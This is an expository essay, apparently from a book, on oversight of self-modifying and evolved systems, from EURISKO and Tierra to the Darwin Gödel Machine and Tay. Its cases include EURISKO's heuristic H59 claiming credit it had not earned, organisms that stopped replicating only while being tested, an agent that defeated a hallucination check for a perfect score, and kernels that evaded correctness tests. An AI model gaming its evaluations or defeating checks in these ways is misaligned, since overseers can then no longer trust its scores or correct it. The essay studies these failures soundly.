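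Lenat stored this loop as units too, because he wanted EURISKO to improve its own control code. For the same reason, he did not distinguish between rules about a subject and rules about rules. This design helped a supervisor, because EURISKO could explain what it was doing and why, and it recorded how long each function took to run, which helped it detect infinite loops. But the design also let a heuristic change other heuristics, itself, and the code that scored it.

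EURISKO handled even the user's requests through its agenda, following Lenat's principle that "the user can request but never demand". Each request became a task with very high, but not infinite, priority, and EURISKO responded quickly to interruptions only because some of its rules made it do so.

Lenat could nevertheless always stop the program. EURISKO ran as an ordinary Lisp program on computers he controlled, and the underlying system could stop it without relying on EURISKO's own code. In Lenat's log of a run on 20 March 1981 (Lenat 1981), the user interrupts the program during its 118th task, looks through the code, and edits two heuristics, H12 and H2, by hand.

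### Nights alone, mornings with Lenat

EURISKO's best-known work was for Traveller, a game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. A fleet could include up to 100 different ships, each with about 50 design choices, which made far too many combinations to search one by one. Lenat, who had never played the game, typed in 146 concepts from the rulebooks and a reasonable starting fleet of 20 large ships.

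The program then ran battles between fleets. After each one, it listed the differences between winner and loser and proposed several general rules, each of which would have favoured the winning design. It tested these rules against the records of earlier battles. If more than one passed, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and ran battles between them.

Lenat left EURISKO running overnight on one or more machines and read the results in the morning, after about 12 hours of computing. A battle took 2 to 30 minutes, so one machine could run about 24 to 360 battles before he saw any results. He then removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he understood and liked. The whole effort took 1,300 hours of processor time.

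In July 1981 EURISKO's fleet won the national tournament. It had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and armed with many small weapons, while most opponents brought about 20 ships with one huge gun each. Several opponents resigned almost at once. The organisers changed the rules, and a new EURISKO fleet won in 1982.

Lenat divided the credit for the win "about 60/40% Lenat/EURISKO" and added that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs and recognised the importance of most of them. He recognised the rest, and he caught errors in its rules that would otherwise have wasted "inordinate amounts of time". His percentages are only an impression, but the win is evidence of what EURISKO could do with a knowledgeable person correcting it every day, rather than on its own.

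The arrangement was also fairly safe. A mistake could go unnoticed for a night or longer, but the harm was mostly lost computer time. Under Wiener's argument about timing, Lenat could tolerate a long delay in detecting mistakes because nothing irreversible was likely to happen first.

Many of the winning designs exploited gaps in the game's rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 82 people became 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and the ship fought on as before. In another battle, the only survivor on one side was a lifeboat so small and agile that nothing could hit it, so EURISKO put such a boat in its fleet as a guarantee against losing.

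Lenat was happy with these loopholes because he wanted to win a tournament, so the score was the goal. But EURISKO used the same sort of search on its own heuristics, whose scores were only proxies for what he wanted.

### The heuristic that took credit

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, quickly rose to a worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited. They examined it and could not see what made it so good, so they monitored it closely while it ran. Whenever EURISKO made a new conjecture with a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. EURISKO rewarded the discoverers of good conjectures, so H59 was rewarded for discoveries it had not made.

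Deleting H59 would not have solved the problem, because other heuristics could do the same. Lenat found this type of "finessing" particularly hard to prevent. The heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, so they would also have had access to any safeguard he added.

If Lenat had written a check that removed a heuristic's name from any conjecture it had not helped to make, the check would also have been editable code. A heuristic could have rewritten or deleted it, along with any second check added to protect the first. A single accidental edit that disabled the check would have been enough for rules like H59 to start receiving undeserved credit again. Their worth would then have risen, and EURISKO would have used them more often.

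Lenat finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. This worked where another editable rule could not, because the heuristics it was meant to restrain could not change it. (Decades later, developers met a similar problem with the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that edits its own code.) Protecting this code meant that EURISKO could no longer improve it. It was also a retreat from Lenat's original design, in which he had seen no need to separate rules from rules about rules.

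The protected code did not make a heuristic's worth score a better measure of its usefulness. A heuristic that could earn undeserved credit without changing that code would still have risen in the ranking, and somebody would still have had to notice. Lenat does not list what the meta-level contained or say whether rules gained undeserved credit in other ways.

The way Lenat caught H59 isn't entirely reassuring either, because he looked at it for having almost the highest score possible. If a rule had used the same trick more sparingly and ended with a worth of 650, it would have looked like a fairly good heuristic, and he would have had much less reason to inspect it. H59 also looked like a success at first. Lenat rewarded heuristics he understood, and this one caught his attention before he understood it.

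For a time, Lenat lost control of part of EURISKO in the narrow sense that his usual corrections could remove a heuristic that took false credit but could not keep others from doing the same. He had to change the program's structure.

### A heuristic against all heuristics

In what Lenat calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", EURISKO created another rule, under which all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. This rule was also machine-made, and EURISKO happened to choose it as one of the first to delete, which ended the problem.

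Lenat attributes this outcome to luck, so it is not an example of oversight working. If EURISKO had reached that rule last, it would have deleted the other heuristics it had created, possibly in one night, before the rule removed itself. Lenat would then have had to restore an earlier version.

Johnson also reports that a mutant heuristic sometimes did little except trigger itself repeatedly, which sent the program into an infinite loop.

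EURISKO did correct some of its own mistakes. One heuristic, H12, had been successful, so the program tried to generalise it by changing an "and" in its conditions to "or". The new version's conditions were met much more often, but it was relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, such as one against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. It gave each rule only some chance of being followed, recorded how the rule performed, and eventually kept the first one and a variant of the second.

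The records showed how often the altered H12 flagged itself as relevant and how often it really was, so comparing the two exposed the fault. The records could not expose H59's fault in this way because H59 had written them itself.

### Why most edits broke the program

Lenat had represented EURISKO's control loop as units so that the program could modify it meaningfully. He wrote that its attempts "always resulted in bugs", which he attributed partly to the program's inadequate knowledge of programming and of how learning works.

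He saw more of this when he gave EURISKO units that described Lisp functions, including about half of its own. Lisp has two tests for equality. EQUAL checks whether two structures have the same contents, while EQ checks whether they are the same object in memory, which is faster. EURISKO correctly conjectured that EQ is a special case of EQUAL and went through its code replacing one with the other. A few of these edits improved the program, but most of the changes from EQUAL to EQ introduced bugs, because two structures can have the same contents without being the same object. Most of the changes from EQ to EQUAL were useless.

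EURISKO then worked out which structures EQ and EQUAL treat alike and so discovered atoms, the indivisible symbols from which Lisp builds everything else. This discovery gave the program a new class of things to modify. EURISKO began overwriting data attached to the atoms and destroyed the environment it was running in. Lenat says that once the program had this capability, "it was hard to prevent it from happening".

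He concluded that a large program is a carefully engineered object whose thousands of pieces are in "a kind of unstable equilibrium". A random change to it will probably produce an error rather than an interesting variant. One reason is that each piece relies on what others do, which engineers who work with learned systems now call entanglement.

This raised the question of why AM had got excellent results by changing Lisp code more or less at random. Lenat answered that AM had been lucky in its subject, mathematics. Lisp has close ties to mathematics, so useful mathematical concepts are often short expressions in Lisp, and a small change to one often gives another. AM had been exploring short pieces of Lisp rather than mathematics itself. As its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, its edits stopped producing much of value.

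In the early versions, each heuristic had one slot for its conditions (IF) and one for its actions (THEN), and many of these slots held more than a page of code. When Lenat let heuristics modify one another, "time after time, the results were terrible".

Lenat and his colleagues solved the problem by dividing the code into smaller pieces of known kinds. They looked through the IF and THEN slots for recurring code. Many heuristics, for example, printed a message when they finished running, so the researchers defined a slot called ThenFinallyPrint, moved the messages there, and deleted the printing commands from the long THEN slots. They repeated this until no general IF or THEN slot remained. The average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3, and EURISKO's edits began to produce a high proportion of useful heuristics.

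Edits tended to work partly because the pieces were short, but also because the type of slot determined what belonged in it. Everything in ThenDefineNewConcepts, for instance, was a series of calls that created new units in a standard format and took about ten seconds per unit. An edit that kept to the format would usually produce something that ran and made sense. To keep the pieces short as its knowledge grew, EURISKO had to go on inventing new types of slot, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

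The new representation solved the problem of meaningless edits, and this was probably Lenat's most important practical advance. But a meaningful edit could still fail to serve his purposes. H59 was a well-formed heuristic, and a program that improves at writing rules may also improve at writing ones that collect credit.

The gains were also smaller than EURISKO's reputation might suggest. After about 500 hours on mathematics, it had considered a thousand new concepts, of which 200 proved interesting. These included 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful types of slot, but none of the heuristics was a powerful new rule about sets or numbers.

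### What the critics and the recovered code add

Almost everything above comes from Lenat's own accounts, and other researchers complained early on that these were hard to check. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna published a critique of AM, objecting broadly that the techniques behind its impressive results remained obscure. *Some Documents on Am and Eurisko*, a later guide to the papers, says that Lenat's informal pseudocode led to misunderstandings among critics. If so, that partly supports the complaint, because careful readers who cannot tell from a description what a program did also cannot tell how much of its success came from the person running it.

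Lenat replied the same year in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, written with the computer scientist John Seely Brown. The word "Appear" in the title is already a concession. Lenat and Brown stress the role of representation and ask "where the meaning really resides" in the concepts that AM found.

Ken Haase, then at MIT, tested this by building his own program, CYRANO (Haase, 1986, *Discovery Systems*). He based the reimplementation on Lenat's reports, conversations with Lenat, and some hours spent using EURISKO. An early version reproduced about half of AM's reported performance. This is decent evidence that the method was real, though it leaves the other half unconfirmed.

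Haase considered Lenat and Brown's explanation correct but incomplete. From AM's starting point, multiplication was only one edit away and finding divisors was only five, so an exhaustive search would have found them. He thought AM's real achievement was forming new concepts, such as number, that it could build on. A discovery program can keep going only if it can do further work on the concepts it produces.

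AM broke this condition at its most celebrated step. Its CANONIZE heuristic looked for a standard form in which things alike in some respect would become identical. Given lists of the same size, it replaced every element with the symbol T, so any list of three elements became T, T, T. AM had found something that behaves like the counting numbers. But CANONIZE could recognise only a handful of simple changes to lists, and the new objects had no structure left for it to work on. Haase (1987), in a second paper with the main title *Discovery Systems*, points out that AM used the heuristic only once, and that it was Lenat who connected the rows of Ts with the idea of number, when he named the result "Numbers".

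That observation fits Lenat's own 60/40 estimate. The person who reads the output also interprets it, and may not notice how much he is adding. Lenat had intended EURISKO's rules about rules to keep the program productive as its concepts changed, but it appeared to Haase that they had not. General rules with the right properties built in had done so instead, and Haase designed CYRANO that way from the start. He thought it unfair, however, to dismiss Lenat's approach, because a program still needs to revise its heuristics to keep succeeding in new domains.

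Outsiders could not examine EURISKO's code while Lenat was alive. When people asked, he said he had not kept a copy. He died in August 2023. That November, a programmer who goes by White_Flame searched for file names mentioned in Lenat's thesis and found the files in a public archive of Stanford's old computer files, where a password had protected them until Lenat's death. White_Flame reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that another user later got EURISKO running "with almost no changes". That user, seveno4, published a version as *EURISKO*, with instructions for starting and stopping the program.

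The recovered material confirms that EURISKO existed and worked much as Lenat described. Lenat's log from March 1981 also gives a less flattering picture of a typical run. EURISKO classed over four-fifths of the specialisations made by a heuristic called H1 as trash, then produced five specialised versions of H1 itself. The only change in one version was that EURISKO had removed some words from its short description. In another, it had changed a number that controlled when a message appeared on the screen.

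A third edit changed the formula H1 used to calculate the worth of any conjecture it proposed. The formula used H1's own worth, and EURISKO replaced H1 in it with the name of another new variant. The edit was trivial, but it shows that the program could change how heuristics awarded scores, and that it chose such changes partly at random. The log also records credit as a list of heuristics' names attached to each task, so a rule such as H59 only had to add a name to a list to gain credit.

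Neither White_Flame nor seveno4 reports having reproduced H59, so that episode still depends on Lenat's account. In Lenat's paper, the heuristic claimed credit for conjectures. Retellings changed these to concepts in Johnson's article and to other heuristics in the entry on the discussion site LessWrong. The LessWrong entry also describes EURISKO as one of the first recursively self-improving systems. EURISKO wrote heuristics that helped it write better ones, but its attempts to improve its own control code all failed, and a person removed its mistakes on most mornings.

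## Systems bred by a test: evolved programs, evolved circuits and self-editing agents

Lenat steered EURISKO by reading its rules most mornings and deleting the bad ones. Engineers who breed a system leave that work to a test they write, which determines which variants the computer copies. They do not write the resulting system and may never read it.

In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) compare digital evolution to breeding horses for speed. They collected 32 accounts from researchers whose evolved systems had surprised them. In one, from 1994, Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures made of jointed blocks to move across the ground, so he scored them on their average speed over ten simulated seconds. He had hoped for limbs or snake-like motion, but got tall, rigid creatures that scored well by falling over. To prevent this, Sims let each creature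 settle before the timing began.

He could have deleted the tall creatures by hand, but the same score would have favoured the next tall one. Lehman and colleagues think that researchers often overestimate how well a score represents what they want.

### Why more search widens the gap between score and quality

Some arithmetic shows why a search tends to find whatever is wrong with its test. Suppose that each candidate has a true quality, *q*, and that the test makes an error, *e*, in measuring it. The two are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Developers see only the score, *s = q + e*. Among candidates with a given score, the average quality is

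*s × Var(q) / [Var(q) + Var(e)] = s/2*.

On average, half of any high score is error. The highest score among *n* candidates has an expected value of √2 times the expected largest of *n* standard normal values. That expected largest value is about 1.54 for 10 candidates and 3.24 for 1,000.

| Candidates tested | Expected score of the winner | Its expected quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
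| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The gap widens because the search selects for large errors as strongly as for high quality. Quality still rises, so developers in this example are right to search more, as long as they don't take the score as the true quality. A more accurate test also helps: if the typical error were half as large, the best of 1,000 would have a quality of 2.9 and a gap of only 0.7.

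Normally distributed errors are rarely large, but a real test may have a loophole that produces a large one. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 gets 10 extra points regardless of its quality. The chance that a search includes such a candidate is 1 per cent with 10 candidates and 63 per cent with 1,000. The larger search raises the winner's average score from about 2.3 to 8.3 but slightly lowers its average quality, from 1.08 to 0.97.

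Testing the winner again helps if the error was due to luck, because a fresh test will on average give its true quality, but not if the test consistently overrates some feature of the candidate. The winner's descendants inherit that feature and the error with it, so such errors accumulate in a population bred for many generations.

### Parasites in Tierra

Around 1990 Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, removed the score altogether in a system called Tierra, described in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*. He thought selection by a fixed test could never be as creative as natural selection. Tierra's short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. The system killed off the oldest programs and those that made the most errors. Copying was slightly faulty, so new variants kept appearing.

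Ray wrote one ancestor program of 80 instructions and put it in a block of memory, the "soup", with room for about 60,000 instructions. In Tierra, a jump came with a short pattern instead of the numbered address used in ordinary machine code, and the computer searched outwards in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern. Ray borrowed the idea from the way protein molecules fit together, to make the code more tolerant of mutation.

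The search could continue past the end of the program that had started it, so a program that had lost its copying instructions could jump to a matching pattern in its neighbour and use the neighbour's instructions to copy itself. One typical parasite had 45 instructions, which left it less to copy than its host. Ray then found hosts immune to the parasites, parasites that got round the immunity, and hyper-parasites that took over the parasites' processor time and drove them to extinction. The hyper-parasites' descendants could reproduce only in groups, and cheats invaded the groups.

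Lehman and colleagues report that Ray had expected to tinker for years before anything interesting happened, but complex ecologies appeared the first time Tierra ran without crashing. "I had no idea that Tierra would get all these different types," he told the University of Delaware's Messenger. The smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor.

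Ray could not predict what his programs would do, but he had not lost control of them, since he had no particular outcome in mind. He did want them to stay inside the machine. He had considered the risk that evolving machine code might produce viruses or worms that would be hard to eradicate because the code kept changing, so he ran Tierra on a virtual computer with its own machine language. The real computer handled the programs only as data. This protection did not depend on anyone noticing an escape in time.

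### Thompson's tone-discriminating chip

A few years later, Adrian Thompson bred a circuit on a real chip at the University of Sussex (*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*). The chip was a grid of cells whose functions and connections depended on bits in its memory. He used a 10 by 10 corner of the grid, configured by 1,800 bits. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and zero for the other.

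An engineer would normally time the tones against a clock, but Thompson allowed no clock and no outside components. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times shorter than the periods the circuit had to distinguish. Many people thought such a circuit could not tell the tones apart.

Thompson began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each string into the chip and played it ten half-second bursts, five of each tone in random order. The score was essentially the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged, and the other 49 came from high-ranking parents, with an average of 2.7 random changes each. Thompson worked on something else during the two to three weeks it took to run 5,000 generations.

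An earlier test, which recorded only whether the voltage was above or below a threshold, failed because small improvements did not raise a circuit's score. He also had to calibrate the final test so that a circuit that just passed its input to its output would score zero. Without this, small measurement effects favoured such useless circuits, and the search could not progress beyond them.

By about generation 4,100 the best circuit looked perfect on an oscilloscope. Only about half of its cells had any path by which they could affect the output. To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson had a program fix cells at constant values, one at a time, and keep each change if the circuit still performed as well. Fixing some of the cells with no path to the output made the circuit perform worse. Thompson suspected that these cells had a very local physical interaction with their neighbours. Lehman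 and colleagues add that the circuit worked only at the temperatures in the laboratory and exploited manufacturing quirks of that one chip.

Thompson never varied the chip or the temperature during the test, so a circuit could depend on both without losing points. He was pleased with the result because he had wanted to see what evolution would do with the physics of silicon. A manufacturer would have had a design that scored perfectly but might fail on another chip.

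His analysis also showed a weakness in approving changes one at a time. In one corner of the circuit, fixing a single cell reduced performance so little that the program did not detect the loss, even though it tested for longer than Thompson had during evolution. The program therefore accepted each change, but once it had fixed all the cells in that corner, the combined loss was quite noticeable. Thompson had to step in and watch the oscilloscope for several minutes after a change.

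### Ofria's screen for unwanted mutations

According to Lehman and colleagues, Charles Ofria of Michigan State University was studying how digital organisms, which are self-copying programs like Ray's, adapt to high mutation rates. His organisms could also speed up their copying by performing certain tasks. To exclude this effect, he wanted to stop part of the evolving population from improving.

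He therefore added an acceptance test. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, put the mutant in an isolated environment and measured how fast it replicated. It eliminated any mutant that was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant for a while, as he expected, and then began to rise.

Ofria eventually found that he had given the mutants the same inputs in every test. Some organisms stopped replicating when they received those inputs and replicated quickly everywhere else. Lehman and colleagues describe them as "playing dead", but the organisms didn't need to know they were being tested. The screen removed mutants that replicated quickly during the test, so the only fast replicators left were those that stopped replicating during it.

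Ofria then gave the mutants random inputs like those in the main environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because some organisms performed the useful tasks only part of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test and could still gain speed afterwards. Requiring a mutant to pass ten such tests would cut its chance to about 1 in 1,000, but about a thousand out of a million mutants of this kind would still get through.

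Ofria finally stopped relying on a separate test environment. He tracked replication rates along each line of descent and removed any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. For a time, he had lost control in the narrow sense that neither his screening test nor his first fix kept replication rates where he wanted them, though he could have switched off the experiment at any time.

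Selection can also make a population harder to steer by reducing the effect of mutations. Lehman and colleagues report that evolved programs tend to fill up with junk code, which does nothing for a program's score but makes a random change less likely to hit something important. The program's offspring more often survive intact, but the population improves more slowly. When researchers let digital organisms evolve their own mutation rate, hoping for better results, the rate fell to zero. Most mutations are harmful, so organisms without them did better in the short run but could no longer adapt.

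### Tests for changes to the learner itself

On Thompson's chip, a fixed program did the copying and mutating. A system that edits its own way of learning needs an acceptance test for changes whose effects may show only much later. In the 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, developed the success-story algorithm for this. As *A Comprehensive Overview and Survey of Recent Advances in Meta-Learning* (2020) gives the criterion, the system's changes must satisfy

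*R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(c₁)]/(t − c₁) < [R(t) − R(c₂)]/(t − c₂) < …*,

where *R(t)* is all the reward received up to time *t*, and *c₁*, *c₂* and so on are the times of the changes still in force. In words, the system must have earned reward faster since each change than since the change before it. If it has not, it undoes its most recent changes until the inequality holds.

Suppose a system changes itself at hour 40, when it has earned 40 points, and again at hour 80, when it has 100. If it has 140 points at hour 100, it has averaged 1.4 points an hour overall, 1.67 since the first change and 2 since the second, so it keeps both changes. If it has only 130, it has averaged 1.5 points an hour since each change. The second change has not raised the rate further, so the system undoes it.

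This automatic rollback lets the system withdraw a change that looked good at first. But the system attributes to a change whatever happens afterwards, so if the tasks became easier at hour 80 for some unrelated reason, a useless change would survive. The reward is also still a proxy score.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he proposed in 2003, requires a proof instead. *Gödel Machines* describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with axioms describing its hardware and initial code, and with a utility function, a formula for what it should maximise. Part of the program searches systematically for proofs. Because a proof must show that making the rewrite now is better than continuing to look for an alternative, Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal. The rewrite may even destroy the part that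 searches for proofs, as *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007) notes.

A proof would rule out rewrites that passed a test only by luck, but it would not bring the utility function any closer to what people want. If the function has a loophole, the machine may correctly prove that exploiting it gives the highest utility. Wiener's warning about the purpose that people put into a machine therefore applies to the Gödel machine as much as to a checkers program. The proof also depends on its axioms, much as the stability proofs that Rohrs criticised depended on assumptions about the plant.

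Developers have not been able to use the method on practical systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that without restrictive assumptions, nobody can prove that a change to an AI system will be beneficial. Its example is a tool for running tests, which might seem certain to help a programming agent but can confuse one that works with a different setup.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

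Zhang and colleagues, some of whom work at the company Sakana AI, replaced the proof with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Their system breeds coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model and the code around it, which gives the model tools and a way of working. The model's weights stay frozen and the agents rewrite only the code. The main experiment worked as follows:

1. The archive starts with one simple agent, which can run commands and edit files.
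2. The system picks a parent from the archive. A high score raises an agent's chance of selection, and having many working offspring lowers it, but no agent's chance is zero.
3. The parent examines the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks. If it can no longer edit code, the system discards it. Otherwise it attempts 50 more, and a very strong agent goes on to 200 in total.
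5. The new agent joins the archive, and the system picks another parent.

To pass the acceptance test, an agent only has to run and be able to edit code. Its score then affects how often it becomes a parent. Zhang and colleagues wanted to keep weak agents that might lead to better ones, and two ancestors of their best agent had scored lower than their own parents.

After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. The other benchmark, Polyglot, covers several programming languages. The best agent could view files by line, replace a chosen piece of text, and pick the best of several attempts at a task. The researchers also ran versions of the method with parts removed to find out which parts mattered.

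| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always branches from the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Self-modification therefore helped, though the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved most of its gain on SWE-bench even when the starting agent made every change. Only 51.3 per cent of the agents produced in the full SWE-bench run could still edit code. Lenat had the same trouble with EURISKO's edits to its own code, but the Darwin Gödel Machine could discard nearly half of its attempts and still improve.

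The Polyglot results show the gap between score and quality in a real search. The winning agent scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks used for selection but 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored 14.0 and 14.2 per cent. On the full benchmark, the gain over the starting agent was therefore about a third smaller, at 16.5 points instead of 24, which is still a large improvement.

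Zhang and colleagues also tested the winners on a different benchmark or with different language models. The SWE-bench winner scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score, and with a newer language model it solved 59.5 per cent of SWE-bench tasks, against 19 per cent for the starting agent. These results are good evidence that it had not merely adapted to one benchmark. But with either of two other models, the Polyglot winner beat the starting agent by little more than one point, which is weak support for the researchers' claim that the improvements generalise across models.

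The researchers ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and limited network access, and monitored their scores and code changes. Nobody had to approve a change before the system used it. The agents could not modify the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. These fixed rules resemble the protected code that Lenat eventually added to EURISKO, although Zhang and colleagues say they left them fixed to save computation.

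### A perfect score without a cure

In a separate experiment, the researchers used the system to correct a fault in its own agents. The language model sometimes made up the results of tools it had not used, such as a log showing that tests had passed when none had run. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that these logs became part of the agent's input, so the agent continued as if its code had passed.

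Zhang and colleagues wrote a check for this fault and ran the system for 150 rounds. The check gave each agent a score from 0 to 2, averaged over three programming tasks. One agent reached 1.67 by reducing the fault. Another reached the maximum of 2 after two modifications in its line of descent, but it still had the fault. A change to its code had defeated the check, despite an explicit instruction meant to prevent this. Sakana AI reports that this also happened in some other cases.

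The score therefore ranked an agent that had defeated the check above one that had made real progress. If the researchers had kept only the highest scorer, as Thompson did in each generation, they would have kept the wrong agent. The agent defeated the check without seeing its code, which the researchers had hidden. They report that such cases were more frequent when they did not hide it.

### Whether these are only bugs in the test

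Sakana AI replies that the researchers caught the false success quickly because the archive records every change. A similar reply can be made for all the cases above, since somebody found the bug in each test and the next version was better. Sims's creatures did learn to move properly, and Ofria got his experiment to work. Lehman and colleagues also describe GenProg, a system that breeds repairs for faulty programs. It once "repaired" a sorting program by making it always return an empty list, which the test counted as sorted. In every GenProg case they describe, better tests or limits on what a program could do eventually led to real repairs.

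Developers do not know in advance how many repairs a test will need. One group of physicists wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, but the search put all the atoms at the same point. After they corrected their energy model, the next search violated another law of physics, and the physicists gave up the collaboration.

Developers may also be unable to explain a system even when they have a complete record of it. Thompson had all 1,800 bits of his circuit and could reload any version of it, but he could only suggest possible reasons why the unconnected cells mattered. Someone still has to decide which records to read. A perfect score after two modifications prompts people to inspect it, as H59's did in EURISKO, but a smaller undeserved gain would not. Lehman and colleagues could collect only the surprises that researchers had noticed, so we cannot tell from their collection how many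 others went unnoticed.

A team looking for good results can miss false ones, as happened in an earlier Sakana AI project. In February 2025, three months before the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, the company announced a system that evolved CUDA kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculation on graphics processors. It claimed that some operations ran 10 to 100 times faster. Within days, outside users tested the published kernels and found that some of the results were wrong. The company acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code and had avoided the correctness check in a number of cases. It strengthened the tests and said it would revise its paper.

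It helped that outsiders could run the code, but the company had already announced the results, and the correction began with readers who doubted them. The reply is right that developers can usually repair a test once they know what is wrong with it. A traceable history helps them explain a suspected fault sooner and makes rollback possible, but someone has to suspect the fault first. In an isolated experiment, a late discovery may waste two weeks of computing. The harm can be much greater if an agent acts outside its test environment, as several laboratory models did in 2026.

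### Successors in 2026

The Darwin Gödel Machine rests on the assumption that an agent that is better at programming tasks is also better at improving itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which addresses this assumption by judging an agent partly by its clade, the agent together with its descendants. This measure is closer to what the developers want to know, but they have to wait for the descendants' scores, which can also be wrong. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task, leaving less opportunity to test a change before the agent uses it.

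*SelfSearch* (2026) tries to search without a reward. Agents revise themselves using records of earlier attempts, and the researchers run SWE-bench only on the final agent from each line of descent. If the benchmark played no part in selecting the agents, its score is a fairer measure of them. But developers then depend on the agents' own use of the records to keep the search useful. Self-modification also seems to have mattered less than in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Having the original agent make every change lowered the score by 1.7 points with one language model and 2.9 with another, compared with 11 points in the earlier system, though differences in models and search methods make this a rough comparison.

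Other researchers are reducing the human role in the loop. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a process that runs without continuous human supervision, and proposes guiding it with automated evaluation because human evaluation cannot keep up. In the paper's account, the evaluator may be a separate program or another model. That evaluator would also need checking, and the worked example above suggests how quickly a long search would find its errors.

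Developers have also made more of the system editable. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), both Hyperagents and an earlier system called Gödel Agent can change how they modify themselves, and this has improved their performance in several fields. Zhang and colleagues had suggested, as future work, letting agents edit the search process. In discussing safety, they also suggested exploring an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it.

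## Systems that learn from their users

The developers of a bred system write its test themselves, so they can at least read and repair the test. Companies that run chatbots and social networks often let the public do part of the scoring. Clicks, comments and ratings cost almost nothing to collect, and they come from the people the company wants to please. But these people have their own purposes, and they respond to what the system has just shown them.

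### The user feedback loop

The loop has the same form as for any self-modifying system, except that people supply the experience, *e*, by reacting to the current version, *v*:

1. The current version acts. A chatbot answers a question, or a ranking program puts some posts at the top of a feed and others where hardly anybody will scroll.
2. Users respond by replying, clicking, sharing, pressing a thumbs-up button or leaving. They can respond only to what they saw.
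3. Software converts the responses into a signal, such as a number of points for each comment.
4. The change rule adjusts the system to produce more of whatever scored well.
5. The next version acts. By now some users have also worked out what the system rewards, and have changed what they write.

*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes a feedback loop on Facebook, in which the ranking and users' behaviour influence each other. One cycle of such a loop may take seconds in a chatbot that learns during conversation, or months if a company collects ratings and uses them to train its next release.

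A test before release can examine the first step thoroughly, but it has little to say about the fifth. Suppose that a ranking change puts 1 percentage point more angry posts into people's feeds, and that a trial measures this correctly. Suppose also that publishers notice which posts do well, and that each extra point of angry posts leads them to supply enough for another *g* points in the next round. The total increase is

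*1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g)*,

as long as *g* is below 1. If *g* is 0.5, the increase is 2 points, and if *g* is 0.8, it is 5. If *g* is 1 or more, the increase continues until something outside the formula stops it. The trial cannot measure *g* if it ends before anybody reacts. Even a long trial with real users may miss it, because few publishers will change their habits to suit the small percentage of readers in a trial.

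### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that wrote like a teenager, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. That day, Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, and would record conversations to tailor its replies to each person. A similar Microsoft chatbot, Xiaoice, had been talking to 15 million people in China.

Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) describes how the company built filters, ran user studies with varied groups and stress-tested the chatbot, then released Tay to a wider public once the company was comfortable with how people were using it. Microsoft had evidence about the people in its studies and the users of its earlier chatbot, Xiaoice, but the public on Twitter included people who wanted to see what they could make Tay write.

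Tay was soon posting racist and sexist messages. International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* reported that Microsoft took it down within 24 hours, while Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* states that it was online for 16 hours. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack in which some users exploited a vulnerability. Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, wrote that the company had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". He added that Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent.

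On 30 March Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter while testing it. The chatbot posted messages about drugs before the company shut it down again. Microsoft could stop Tay at any time, but for a few hours its filters had failed to keep the chatbot's output within the limits the company intended.

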